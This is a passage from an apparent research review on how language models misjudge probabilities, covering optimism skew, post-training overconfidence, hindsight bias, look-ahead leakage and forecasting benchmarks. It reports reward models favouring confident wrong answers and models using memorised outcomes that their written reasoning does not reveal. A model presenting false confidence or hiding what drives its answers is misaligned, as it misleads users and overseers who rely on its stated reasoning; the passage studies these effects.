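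Averaging the two answers can reveal that second kind of lean. For the student, GPT-5.4's direct answer was 72% and its implied answer was 80%, so its balanced estimate of success is 76%. Cho and Koshiyama give six models' average answers to the two questions, from a smaller pilot run. I calculated the last column here from those averages.

| Model | Average answer about success | Average answer about failure | Skew | Balanced estimate of success |
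|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +10 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +4 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −8 | 47% |

The skews span 21 points, but the balanced estimates span only five, and all of them are close to 50%. On the whole, these six models did not treat success as much more likely than failure. The test can't show whether their estimates are too high, because Cho and Koshiyama made up the students and nobody knows how many such students pass. Cho and Koshiyama say that the test measures consistency, not accuracy. If 30% of students like this one passed, an estimate of 46% would be far too high.

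The same limit applies to a finding that bears on hindsight. Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable or one unfavourable sentence to each situation. For example, a start-up had either kept several customers through multiple contract cycles or seen its costs rise almost as fast as its revenue. The choice of sentence moved GPT-5.4's estimates by 20.5 points and Sonnet's by 25.8. Details like these are common in retrospective accounts, so hindsight could explain part of the effect. But loyal customers do help a company, and we can't measure how much they help when the start-up is invented.

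### Eleven models before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also ran the test on eleven base models and the assistants built from them. Each model's name ends with its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Skew of base model | Skew of assistant | Usable replies from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | at least 91% |
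| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | at least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | at least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | 58–63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | 58–63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | at least 91% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | 11% |

The positive scores of most assistants are poor evidence that models inherit optimism from pretraining text. If that text made every model optimistic and the skew measured this optimism, all eleven base models would have positive scores, but five have negative ones. Post-training also lowered the score of every Qwen model and raised that of every Llama model. The pretraining text cannot explain these changes, because it was the same before and after.

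These results are also not evidence that text has no effect, because a base model could have learned from its text to overrate success consistently and still have a skew of zero. The comparison does show that post-training can move stated probabilities a long way, by 41 points for Llama-3.2-1B and by more than 50 for Gemma-2-2B. Changes that large could make a moderate bias from text disappear or double.

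The base models' scores are also less reliable than the assistants'. Each model had to follow about a thousand tokens of instructions and reply in a fixed, computer-readable format, which base models have not learned to do. Only about one in nine of Mistral-Small's replies was usable. Even readable replies might not be meaningful. Llama-3.2-1B's skew of −33.7 means that its answers about success and failure added up to only 66 on average, which seems to reflect confusion more than pessimism.

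Earlier research found that people write more positively in some languages than in others, so a model that absorbed the tone of its training text should score differently in each. In the same paper, Cho and Koshiyama tested 17 models in six languages. The typical spread was 7.2 points between models within a language and 1.5 points between languages within a model, and the scores did not follow the known differences in tone. This is only modest evidence against an effect of tone, because a model may learn most of its judgement from English text and apply it in every language.

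Researchers could run a sharper test by asking base models and assistants both questions about restaurants whose survival or closure appears in government employment records. They could then compare each model's balanced estimates with the share that survived. If the base models' estimates were too high, the training text would be the more likely cause, whereas overestimates from the assistants alone would more likely come from post-training.

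### Calibrated before, overconfident after

The evidence on overconfidence is stronger, because most of it comes from questions with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the best-known example, shows calibration curves for GPT-4 before and after post-training. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the confidence was the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D. The base model's curve lay close to the diagonal, but the post-trained model's curve was clearly worse. GPT-4 had not lost knowledge, since the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried.

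Post-training also worsens calibration in newer models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base models and assistants from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The base models' expected calibration error averaged 0.06. The assistants averaged 0.19 when they received the questions in the same plain format and 0.22 in the usual chat format, so most of the increase came from post-training rather than the chat format. Accuracy rose by about five points over the same steps.

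Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the assistants how confident they were in an answer that appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident, depending on the method, when the answer appeared to be their own. This effect has no obvious connection with how often people write about success.

Asking models for a percentage did not help in this study. The calibration error of stated percentages averaged 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for assistants in the chat format. The researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, and only one was right, so an error of 0.61 is possible only if the models gave high percentages to many wrong answers. This looks like the bias that OptimismBench detects toward whatever the question names. The same bias may also explain why these results differ from earlier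 research in which an assistant's stated percentages were more reliable than its word probabilities.

Drawing marbles at random is a cleaner example, because survivorship and hindsight have no bearing on the result. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a summary by researchers at the AI company Kensho, describes a sentence in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 99.7% of its probability to "red" as the colour drawn. Much of this skew appears after models learn to follow instructions. The newer GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, still always favoured the more numerous colour.

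Post-training does not always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their post-trained assistants on sorting users' requests by purpose. Calibration was worse in five of the assistants and better in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.07. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found a significant decline on many measures of uncertainty, but also large differences between models.

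Post-training can even remove errors that models learn from text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and that training GPT-4 on human ratings improved it greatly. The claim that nine in ten restaurants fail in their first year is a misconception of this type. Post-training could plausibly correct a model's belief about the overall failure rate while making it too sure about whether a particular restaurant will fail.

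### Rewards for sounding sure

Developers who train on human ratings usually build a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and then adjust the assistant to earn higher scores from it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested what these models score highly. They took pairs of replies, one better and one worse, and added to each a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

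When two replies were identical except for the confidence score, the reward models consistently preferred the confident one, even if the reply was bad. When the worse reply had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than before. Leng and colleagues also compared assistants before and after this stage of training. On a set of common-sense questions, the models gave a broad range of confidence scores before the training and mostly scores near the top after it.

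An experiment by Leng and colleagues supports the causal link. They retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones, and used it to train an assistant from Llama 3 8B. On school mathematics problems, the assistant's calibration error was 6.4 points lower and its accuracy 2.7 points higher than after ordinary training. The original training text was the same in both cases, so the rewards caused the difference.

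Reward models' preference for "Confidence: 9" might come partly from text in which experts sound sure of themselves. These models usually start out as language models, and the data developers then train them on rarely contains numerical confidence scores. Leng and colleagues did not test where the preference came from.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. Most of these give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt, so it scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that training improves what developers measure,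 and that they seldom measure calibration.

Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model in advance how many points a wrong answer loses. If the penalty is nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Their argument explains why an assistant would name a birthday it doesn't know. It is less useful for explaining why one would give a restaurant an 85% chance instead of 60%, because stated percentages don't affect right-or-wrong scores. It also identifies the incentives but doesn't measure how much they change a model.

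### Hard questions and easy ones

How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 assistants on six sets of questions, following a plan registered in advance. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on law-school logic problems and on spotting false answers, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

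Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence falls less than accuracy as tasks get harder. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy test to 50% on a hard one, while its confidence falls only from 90% to 75%. The model is then underconfident by 5 points on the easy test and overconfident by 25 on the hard one. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same tendency in each of 12 models. Their confidence minus their accuracy ranged from −3 to +41 points on standard tasks and from +20 to +63 on hard ones.

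A study that tests only assistants, and uses hard questions, will find overconfidence regardless of the effects of the training text or post-training. Comparing base models with assistants avoids this problem if both answer the same questions.

Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test with known probabilities that is closer to the restaurant question. Given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, a model guesses the age at death, then gives the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities from US government life tables.

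For the one-year range, the models gave an average chance of 34.2%, and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they gave 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. Both forecasts are too close to 50%, which is the reverse of the error that hindsight in training text should produce. Michael and colleagues instead describe the pattern as overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

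The results differed greatly between types of model. The five models designed to reason before answering were 53.5% confident on average, and their guesses had a 54.2% chance of being close enough. The other six were 66.5% confident, and their guesses had a 52.8% chance. All 11 had gone through post-training, so it does not necessarily ruin a model's calibration. However, the life tables may have been in the training text, so models may do worse on subjects without such thorough published tables, such as noodle bars.

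### Base models and uncertain outcomes

If survivorship in text causes the distortion, base models should overestimate the chance of success wherever writers underreport failure. If hindsight causes it, base models' probabilities should be too extreme, and more so as descriptions get longer. If post-training causes it, base models should do well on the same questions that assistants get wrong. Results on trivia questions support the third explanation, but they test the other two only weakly.

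In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 models on outcomes that even a perfect forecaster could not be sure of. They gave each model ten facts about a person from the US Census Bureau's 2018 survey, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Two people with the same ten facts can have different incomes, so the right probability is often far from 0 or 100%. The models are two years old, but the design suits the question well.

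When the researchers read the probabilities of the two multiple-choice answers, the base models' probabilities were close to 50%, while the assistants' were often near 0 or 100%. The base version of Llama 3 70B was 7 points less confident than it should have been, and the assistant was 22 points too confident. Both versions ranked people by income equally well, so post-training had added confidence without adding information. The same thing happened when people's descriptions contained only two facts.

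This result is evidence that hindsight isn't the source of extreme word probabilities, at least for questions of this kind. Hindsight could still be the source for restaurants, because a list of census answers is very different from an article explaining why a restaurant closed.

Asking for the probability as a number reversed the pattern, with the base models more overconfident than the assistants, whose confidence was about right on average. For GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version, the calibration error was 0.24 with multiple choice and 0.05 with a number. Base models may be copying people's overconfident percentages. If so, training text causes one kind of overconfidence and post-training causes another, and the way the question asks for the probability determines which one a user sees.

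The census results also suggest that some small models leaned toward the better outcome before post-training. About 37% of the people earned more than $50,000. On the multiple-choice version, the assistants built from Google's Gemma models confidently put everyone in the higher group, so they were right 37% of the time. The base version of Gemma 7B was also right 37% of the time, and that of Llama 3 8B 38%, which suggests that they too gave nearly everyone better than even odds of the higher income. This lean might reflect text that covers well-paid people more than others, or text from later years, when wages were higher. The larger base models were right 62% to 70% of the time, so most of them cannot have leaned as far the same way.

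## Experiments in which the outcome is already known

The census questions did not reveal what a person earned. Researchers can also deliberately let knowledge of the outcome into an experiment to see how it affects a model's estimates. They can state the outcome in the question, have someone who has seen the whole case choose the evidence, or ask about past events whose outcomes the model learned in training.

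### Remembering an answer and overrating the clues

If a model's training data records that a restaurant lasted, the model may simply reproduce that outcome when asked for a forecast. This leaked answer improves the forecast for that restaurant but doesn't help with one that opens tomorrow. The model may also have learned from such stories that hard-working owners succeed, and apply that to every restaurant, including new ones. This distorts its estimate of how predictable success is and makes its forecasts worse.

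Memorizing outcomes improves a model's test score, while relying on misleading clues worsens it. Suppose 60 of 100 restaurants last. A model that has memorized every outcome, and gives the survivors a 90% chance of lasting and the closures 10%, has a Brier score of 0.01. The model in the earlier example, which took journalists' explanations at face value, scored 0.30. A model that has memorized 70 of the outcomes and relies on misleading clues for the other 30 would score 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.30, or about 0.10. A researcher who tested it on past restaurants would think it an excellent forecaster, but it would score 0.30 on new ones.

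### Telling a model what happened

Fischhoff stated an outcome and asked how likely it had been. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias, they wrote two versions of a management decision that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. They filled in the specifics from 200 invented situations, such as a manager deciding whether to go ahead with the final trials of a drug. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models.

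This result gives little information about the size of the bias. Malberg and colleagues measured how far each of the two answers was from a reference value, then divided the difference between the two distances by the larger one. Answers 10 and 20 points from the reference therefore get the same score as answers 40 and 80 points from it. The score can show that a detail influenced a model, but not whether it moved a probability by 10 points or by 40.

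Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured hindsight shift using 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. In an invented example of the same kind, a woman leaves her umbrella on a train and then either gets wet or buys a new one. Jhang first asked the model for the chance of each outcome without saying what had happened. In a separate conversation, Jhang stated that one of them had occurred, told the model to set this aside, and asked what it would have predicted from the situation alone. Jhang then repeated this step with the other outcome. The hindsight shift is the average difference, in percentage points, between the second estimate and the first.

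People usually rate an outcome as more likely after learning that it occurred, and among Fischhoff's students the increase was 9.2 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash instead rated it as slightly less likely. By Jhang's statistical bounds, the decrease was at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Sonnet, and 0.3 or 2.4 for Flash, depending on its setting.

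The models may have been overcorrecting. When Jhang left out the instruction to ignore the outcome, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet and 0.9 points higher for Flash at its high setting. The answer format also mattered. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one raised Flash's hindsight shift by 4.5 points at the high setting and made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 10.7 points less sure of an outcome that the question had just stated. Effects of two or three points are hard to interpret when the format alone can change an answer that much.

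The experiment has other limits. Jhang planned to test for a rise, so the fall is a descriptive finding rather than a confirmed prediction. The situations come from a set published in 2011, which the models have probably seen, so even the first estimates may reflect some memory of the intended answers. The situations are also very short, so an outcome such as a lost umbrella leaves little to explain, and hindsight bias in people seems to depend on finding an explanation.

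The test also can't detect hindsight that a model absorbed in training. If a model has learned from retrospective text that events are more predictable than they are, its estimates are already too extreme before it is told an outcome. Subtracting the first estimate from the second removes that error, so a model could have a hindsight shift of zero and still be badly overconfident about new restaurants.

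Other experiments have found shifts in the human direction. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on legal responsibility with language models and found much larger hindsight effects than in people. Jhang's models are newer than those Almeida tested, and legal cases involve harm, which people want explained. Either difference could account for the conflicting results.

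Nakayashiki and Jhang both also cite a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues, in which giving models a patient's complete timeline shifted their judgements. If a patient turns out to have had a blood infection, that is real evidence about what the fever on the first day meant, so the shift is a mistake only when the question is what a doctor could have known that day.

### Turning luck into a rule

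Nakayashiki's experiment tested whether hindsight gets into text that a model writes and later reads. Many software agents now keep notes on their past runs. An agent that fails through bad luck might blame its decision in those notes, then follow that lesson the next time.

Each of 256 invented tasks offered two interchangeable tools. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, one had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had chosen one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned that run a success or a failure. A model wrote a lesson from the run. A new session of the same model then read the log, the previous result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next. One more result could not change which tool had the better record in the log.

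After the better tool failed by chance, models given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. Models with the same log and information about the same failure, but an irrelevant note instead of the lesson, did so 0.4% of the time. The effect was 18.1 percentage points when the log lacked information on whether failures were independent, a case where it is not unreasonable to suspect a continuing fault. It was 4.2 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, which makes that suspicion a mistake.

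Among the 11 models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons, whereas Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time after reading a lesson from a chance failure. In one lesson it wrote, Opus described a single failure as "expected variance".

Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This doesn't contradict Denrell's argument that readers of management books copy risky firms that got lucky, because those readers see only the winners, while Nakayashiki's models had a log of every run.

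Failures have this effect partly because of the writing instructions. The standard instruction after a failed run asks for "recovery procedures", which implies that something needs fixing. When Nakayashiki used the same instruction for both outcomes and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, the rate of bad choices fell to 3.1%.

### Choosing evidence with the whole case in view

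A briefing can reveal what happened later even if every fact in it was public at the time. *Frontier Autolab*, a 2026 paper that simulates companies run by language models over fifty years of technological change, describes a briefing for 1990 that highlights a hypertext proposal made at the physics laboratory CERN in 1989. The paper counts this as a leak. The proposal led to the World Wide Web, but a writer in 1990 would have had little reason to single it out. Fettach and De Bie list a similar habit, selectively quoting early warnings, among the signs of hindsight bias.

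Medical cases let researchers measure the effect of such selection because most patients' files end with a diagnosis. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, compared two ways of giving a model evidence about 181 cases. In the foresight condition, DeepSeek V3.2 read the patient's first complaint and asked for facts one at a time, without knowing what it would find. In the hindsight condition, it read the whole file except the diagnosis and ranked the most useful facts. A fresh session then made a diagnosis from the complaint and the top-ranked facts.

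After three requests, the model in the foresight condition was right in 33.1% of cases. With the three top-ranked facts, it was right in 73.5%. Ling also asked the model to divide its probability among a fixed list of diagnoses. The top three facts raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by 0.298 on average, and three requests raised it by 0.075.

Part of the gap arose because some requests found nothing or repeated a known fact, so three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average. When Ling gave both conditions the same number of facts, accuracy with the top-ranked facts was 63.0%, still 30 points higher. Ling also included only cases that the model could solve from the complete file, which favoured the hindsight condition.

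The remaining gap looks like the restaurant owner's flattering clue, but the facts behind it can be good evidence. One patient, a 22-year-old man with a swollen, painful ring finger, had torn a tendon from the bone. In the foresight condition, the model received the information that the swelling was getting worse and the joint was tender, and it diagnosed an infected joint. The facts ranked highest in the hindsight condition were that the finger had caught in another player's jersey and that he couldn't bend its last joint. Those facts would suggest a torn tendon in any patient, whereas the owner's long hours seemed informative only because journalists mentioned them selectively.

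Another of Ling's experiments also suggests that the chosen facts were more informative. In 33 cases the model had misdiagnosed, adding the top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding another unseen fact from the same file. Good evidence should raise both accuracy and the probability of the right answer, so a rise in both is not a sign of overconfidence.

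The model that ranked the facts in this experiment wasn't given the diagnosis, so it is a weaker imitation of a journalist who knows that a restaurant closed. In an earlier comparison of ten models, the selector was given the diagnosis. The models were right in 86.5% of cases when given the selected facts and 74.2% when they had to ask, but Ling does not combine these results with the others because the cases and procedures differed.

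A sharper test would give the selector a false diagnosis. If the facts it chose then made a second model confident in that diagnosis, the selection alone would have caused that confidence. The test would need many cases, because when Ling repeated questions with identical evidence, the leading diagnosis changed 38% to 53% of the time.

### Case histories written after the diagnosis

Case histories written after a diagnosis are closer to the text that models learn from. Researchers often test medical models on cases from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) compared text from such summaries with the main complaint, vital signs and medical history that one US medical centre had recorded when the same patients arrived. Four models read both versions of 1,053 emergency cases and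 chose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

| Text the models read | Correct diagnoses | Correct after deleting diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the arrival record | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary written by a language model from the later file | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History in the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Diagnostic accuracy was 14 to 20 points higher with the later texts, and deleting the names of diseases did not narrow the gap. Writing style explains little of the gap, since rewriting the arrival record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. In a second group of 1,091 patients, the gaps were 11 and 18 points.

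Much of the information came from ordinary symptom words. One was "melena", meaning black stools caused by bleeding, which often appeared in cases of bleeding in the gut. The patient may have mentioned it on arrival, or a doctor may have emphasized it only after finding the bleed. The arrival record also lacks the emergency doctor's interview. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

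The designers of these experiments have worried more about leaks through simulated test results. When a model requests a test that the patient never had, a simulator invents a result, often after being given the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues trained programs to predict the diagnosis from real laboratory results, then gave them simulated ones. Giving the simulator the diagnosis raised the programs' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Hiding the name of a disease from a model is therefore poor protection if someone who knew the diagnosis wrote the rest of the text.

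This is the closest real measurement of the mechanism in the restaurant example. If hindsight explains part of the gap, a symptom mentioned in a discharge summary is stronger evidence of a disease than the same symptom mentioned on arrival. A model that learned the connection from summaries would then give the symptom too much weight when a new patient listed it among a dozen others. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than calibration, so the size of any resulting overconfidence is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by training a model on discharge histories and testing how well calibrated its probabilities are on arrival records.

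### Outcomes stored in the model

On 28 July 2020, a headline reported that Kodak's shares had tripled on news of a loan to make drug ingredients. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes asking a language model whether this was good or bad for the share price. The model answered "good" with complete confidence, and the shares had in fact risen another 318% the day after the headline. The answer doesn't show whether the model reasoned that a loan helps a struggling company or remembered the surge, which the press covered widely.

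In 2024, Sarkar and Vafa proposed testing models for look-ahead bias, the use of later knowledge, by asking about things that nobody could have predicted from the information given. If a model reads a company's earnings call from autumn 2019 and lists a pandemic among the coming risks, it is almost certainly using later knowledge. They found this bias when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies.

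Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date. *ExAnte* (2026), a test of reasoning under such limits, found that models frequently use later information anyway. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this information helps them. Nine models were given 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, so the models could have read the answers, and the others resolved after every cutoff.

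Without the instruction, the models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Adding the instruction closed 48% of this gap. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, so the later questions were not much harder.

A comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. Questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024 did so before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

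The models' written reasoning did not show the leak. An automated check found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the explanations that models wrote under the date limit. Models trained to reason referred to later events least often but had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 against 0.067 for the others. This limits methods that search a model's stated reasons for leaks, because they can catch only the leaks that the model writes down. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), for example, checks each claim in those reasons for later information and weights it by its importance to the decision.

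In one sense, these models showed the hindsight bias that Jhang's did not, since they couldn't return to an earlier state of knowledge. The source of the outcome may explain the difference. A model can be told to ignore a specific sentence in its prompt, but a memory from training may affect its answer without ever appearing in words. The models and questions also differed. The leak improved the models' scores, so it is not evidence that they misjudge how predictable new events are.

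### Crises that follow a false date

Stored knowledge can also make a forecast worse. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data and asked for eight hypotheses, each predicting a rise or a fall. Some snapshots had the true date, some had no date, and others had a date wrong by five and a half years. A model that reasoned only from the data would give the same answers under any date.

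Jia compared how often the models predicted falls in calm years and in crisis months, such as those of the 2008 financial crisis and the start of the pandemic. When the snapshots had false dates, the pessimism tended to follow the dates, so economic data from an ordinary month could produce a gloomy forecast if it was labeled 2008. The difference between crisis and calm months was larger when Jia sorted the answers by false date than by true date, by 49.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45.0 points for Claude Sonnet 5.

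Both this effect and a related one, in which adding the true date changed the forecasts, appeared in all six 2026 models and four of the five 2025 models. Neither appeared in the three 2024 models that gave usable results. Model size does not explain the pattern, because the dates affected a small Qwen model from 2026 but not a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 2024, even though the Llama model had memorized past outcomes.

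In a similar test, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) give a model the same data with the true date and with a date in the far future. If the answers differ systematically, the date is influencing them.

These false forecasts resemble distorted judgement more than leaked answers, because the model predicts a crisis from data that contains none. But the error depends on a date covered in the model's training data. For new events, the more important question is whether a situation that only resembles 2008 would lead to the same pessimistic predictions, and changing dates can't test that. Jia also recorded only the direction of each prediction, so the results do not show whether the models' probabilities were too extreme.

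Jia's method also estimates where a model's memory of outcomes ends. Of seven models with official cutoff dates, five stopped recalling outcomes three to eight months before the official date, one stopped on that date, and one stopped a month later. Anyone testing a model on events after its cutoff should therefore leave a margin.

### Trading tests

Leaked answers can be expensive in finance, where developers test trading systems on past prices before risking money. Jia cites *Profit Mirage*, a 2025 audit of five such systems built on language models. It measured the Sharpe ratio, the return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return varies. The ratio fell by 51% to 62% after the models' cutoffs.

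Memory is a likely cause of the fall but not the only possible one. Developers may have adjusted their systems to do well on past data, and markets may have changed. Comparing models with different cutoffs over the same months, as Li and colleagues did with forecasting questions, would help separate these explanations.

Li, Kim and colleagues ran broader trading tests covering two decades and more than 100 shares, including delisted ones. The models' strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. A consistent bias toward expecting success would make a strategy too aggressive in both cases, so it would not produce this pattern.

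Look-ahead bias appears to be small in some uses. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He and colleagues used time-locked models to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. The Sharpe ratios were comparable to those from a much larger Llama model trained on later text, and they concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in this task. Li, Wang and colleagues also found a small effect for business questions, where the gap that remained after their instruction was 0.010, compared with 0.111 for questions about politics and world affairs. One reason may be that far more documents record who won a presidential election than how an ordinary company's shares moved on a given day.

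## Forecasts of events not yet decided

Live tests use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the model can't have learned the outcomes in training. These tests take months, so most researchers still use past events, but a few organisations now run live tests continuously.

### Models against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. A program builds the other questions from data series such as share prices.

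In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. A later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported 0.102 for xAI's Grok 4.20 and a gap of 0.017. By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, and the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

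The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and answered different questions from the newest systems. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty but warns that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

ForecastBench also lets systems see the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August 2026. Of these, 442 had scored worse than the price available to them, and none had clearly beaten it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though some important areas showed a consistent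 bias. A model that copies a well-calibrated crowd will look well calibrated too, whatever it learned from its training text.

Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' predictions from the AI systems, or bots, that compete with them. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer tournament, on a scale where zero is a tie. A difference that small could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In spring 2026, Metaculus put the bots 1.25 points behind over 99 questions, with a plausible range from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. The best people still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among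 the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament, the Metaculus Cup, in August 2026.

These results rule out a large distortion in the best systems' final forecasts, but not a moderate one. If an unbiased forecaster added ten percentage points to every probability, its Brier score would worsen by only 0.1², or 0.01. That is less than the gap between Grok 4.20 and the superforecasters.

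### What search and recalibration add

The systems at the top of these rankings combine a language model with news searches, repeated runs and adjustments to the result. Each of these steps could remove an error that the model learned from text or introduce a new one.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each step in a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 498 ForecastBench questions, letting the model run its own searches improved the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114. The 0.114 score was an average of ten runs, and a single run with search scored 0.118. Recalibration then brought the score to 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111.

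The recalibration method, Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant, here √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 60% becomes 67%, one of 85% becomes 95%, and one of 40% becomes 33%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change. This corrects forecasts that are too cautious, but it can't correct a bias towards "yes". If a model's forecast is 60% when it should be 45%, the adjustment increases the error.

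Most of these tests used past questions, and a search engine can return articles published after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they changed the forecast to 50% on every question that had several suspicious results, the score hardly changed.

The system also forecast prediction markets in a small live test in August 2025, without seeing any prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, while the market prices scored 0.111. On a harder set of 1,610 past forecasts, the market did better, at 0.111 against the system's 0.126. An average of the two that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the market price did not reflect.

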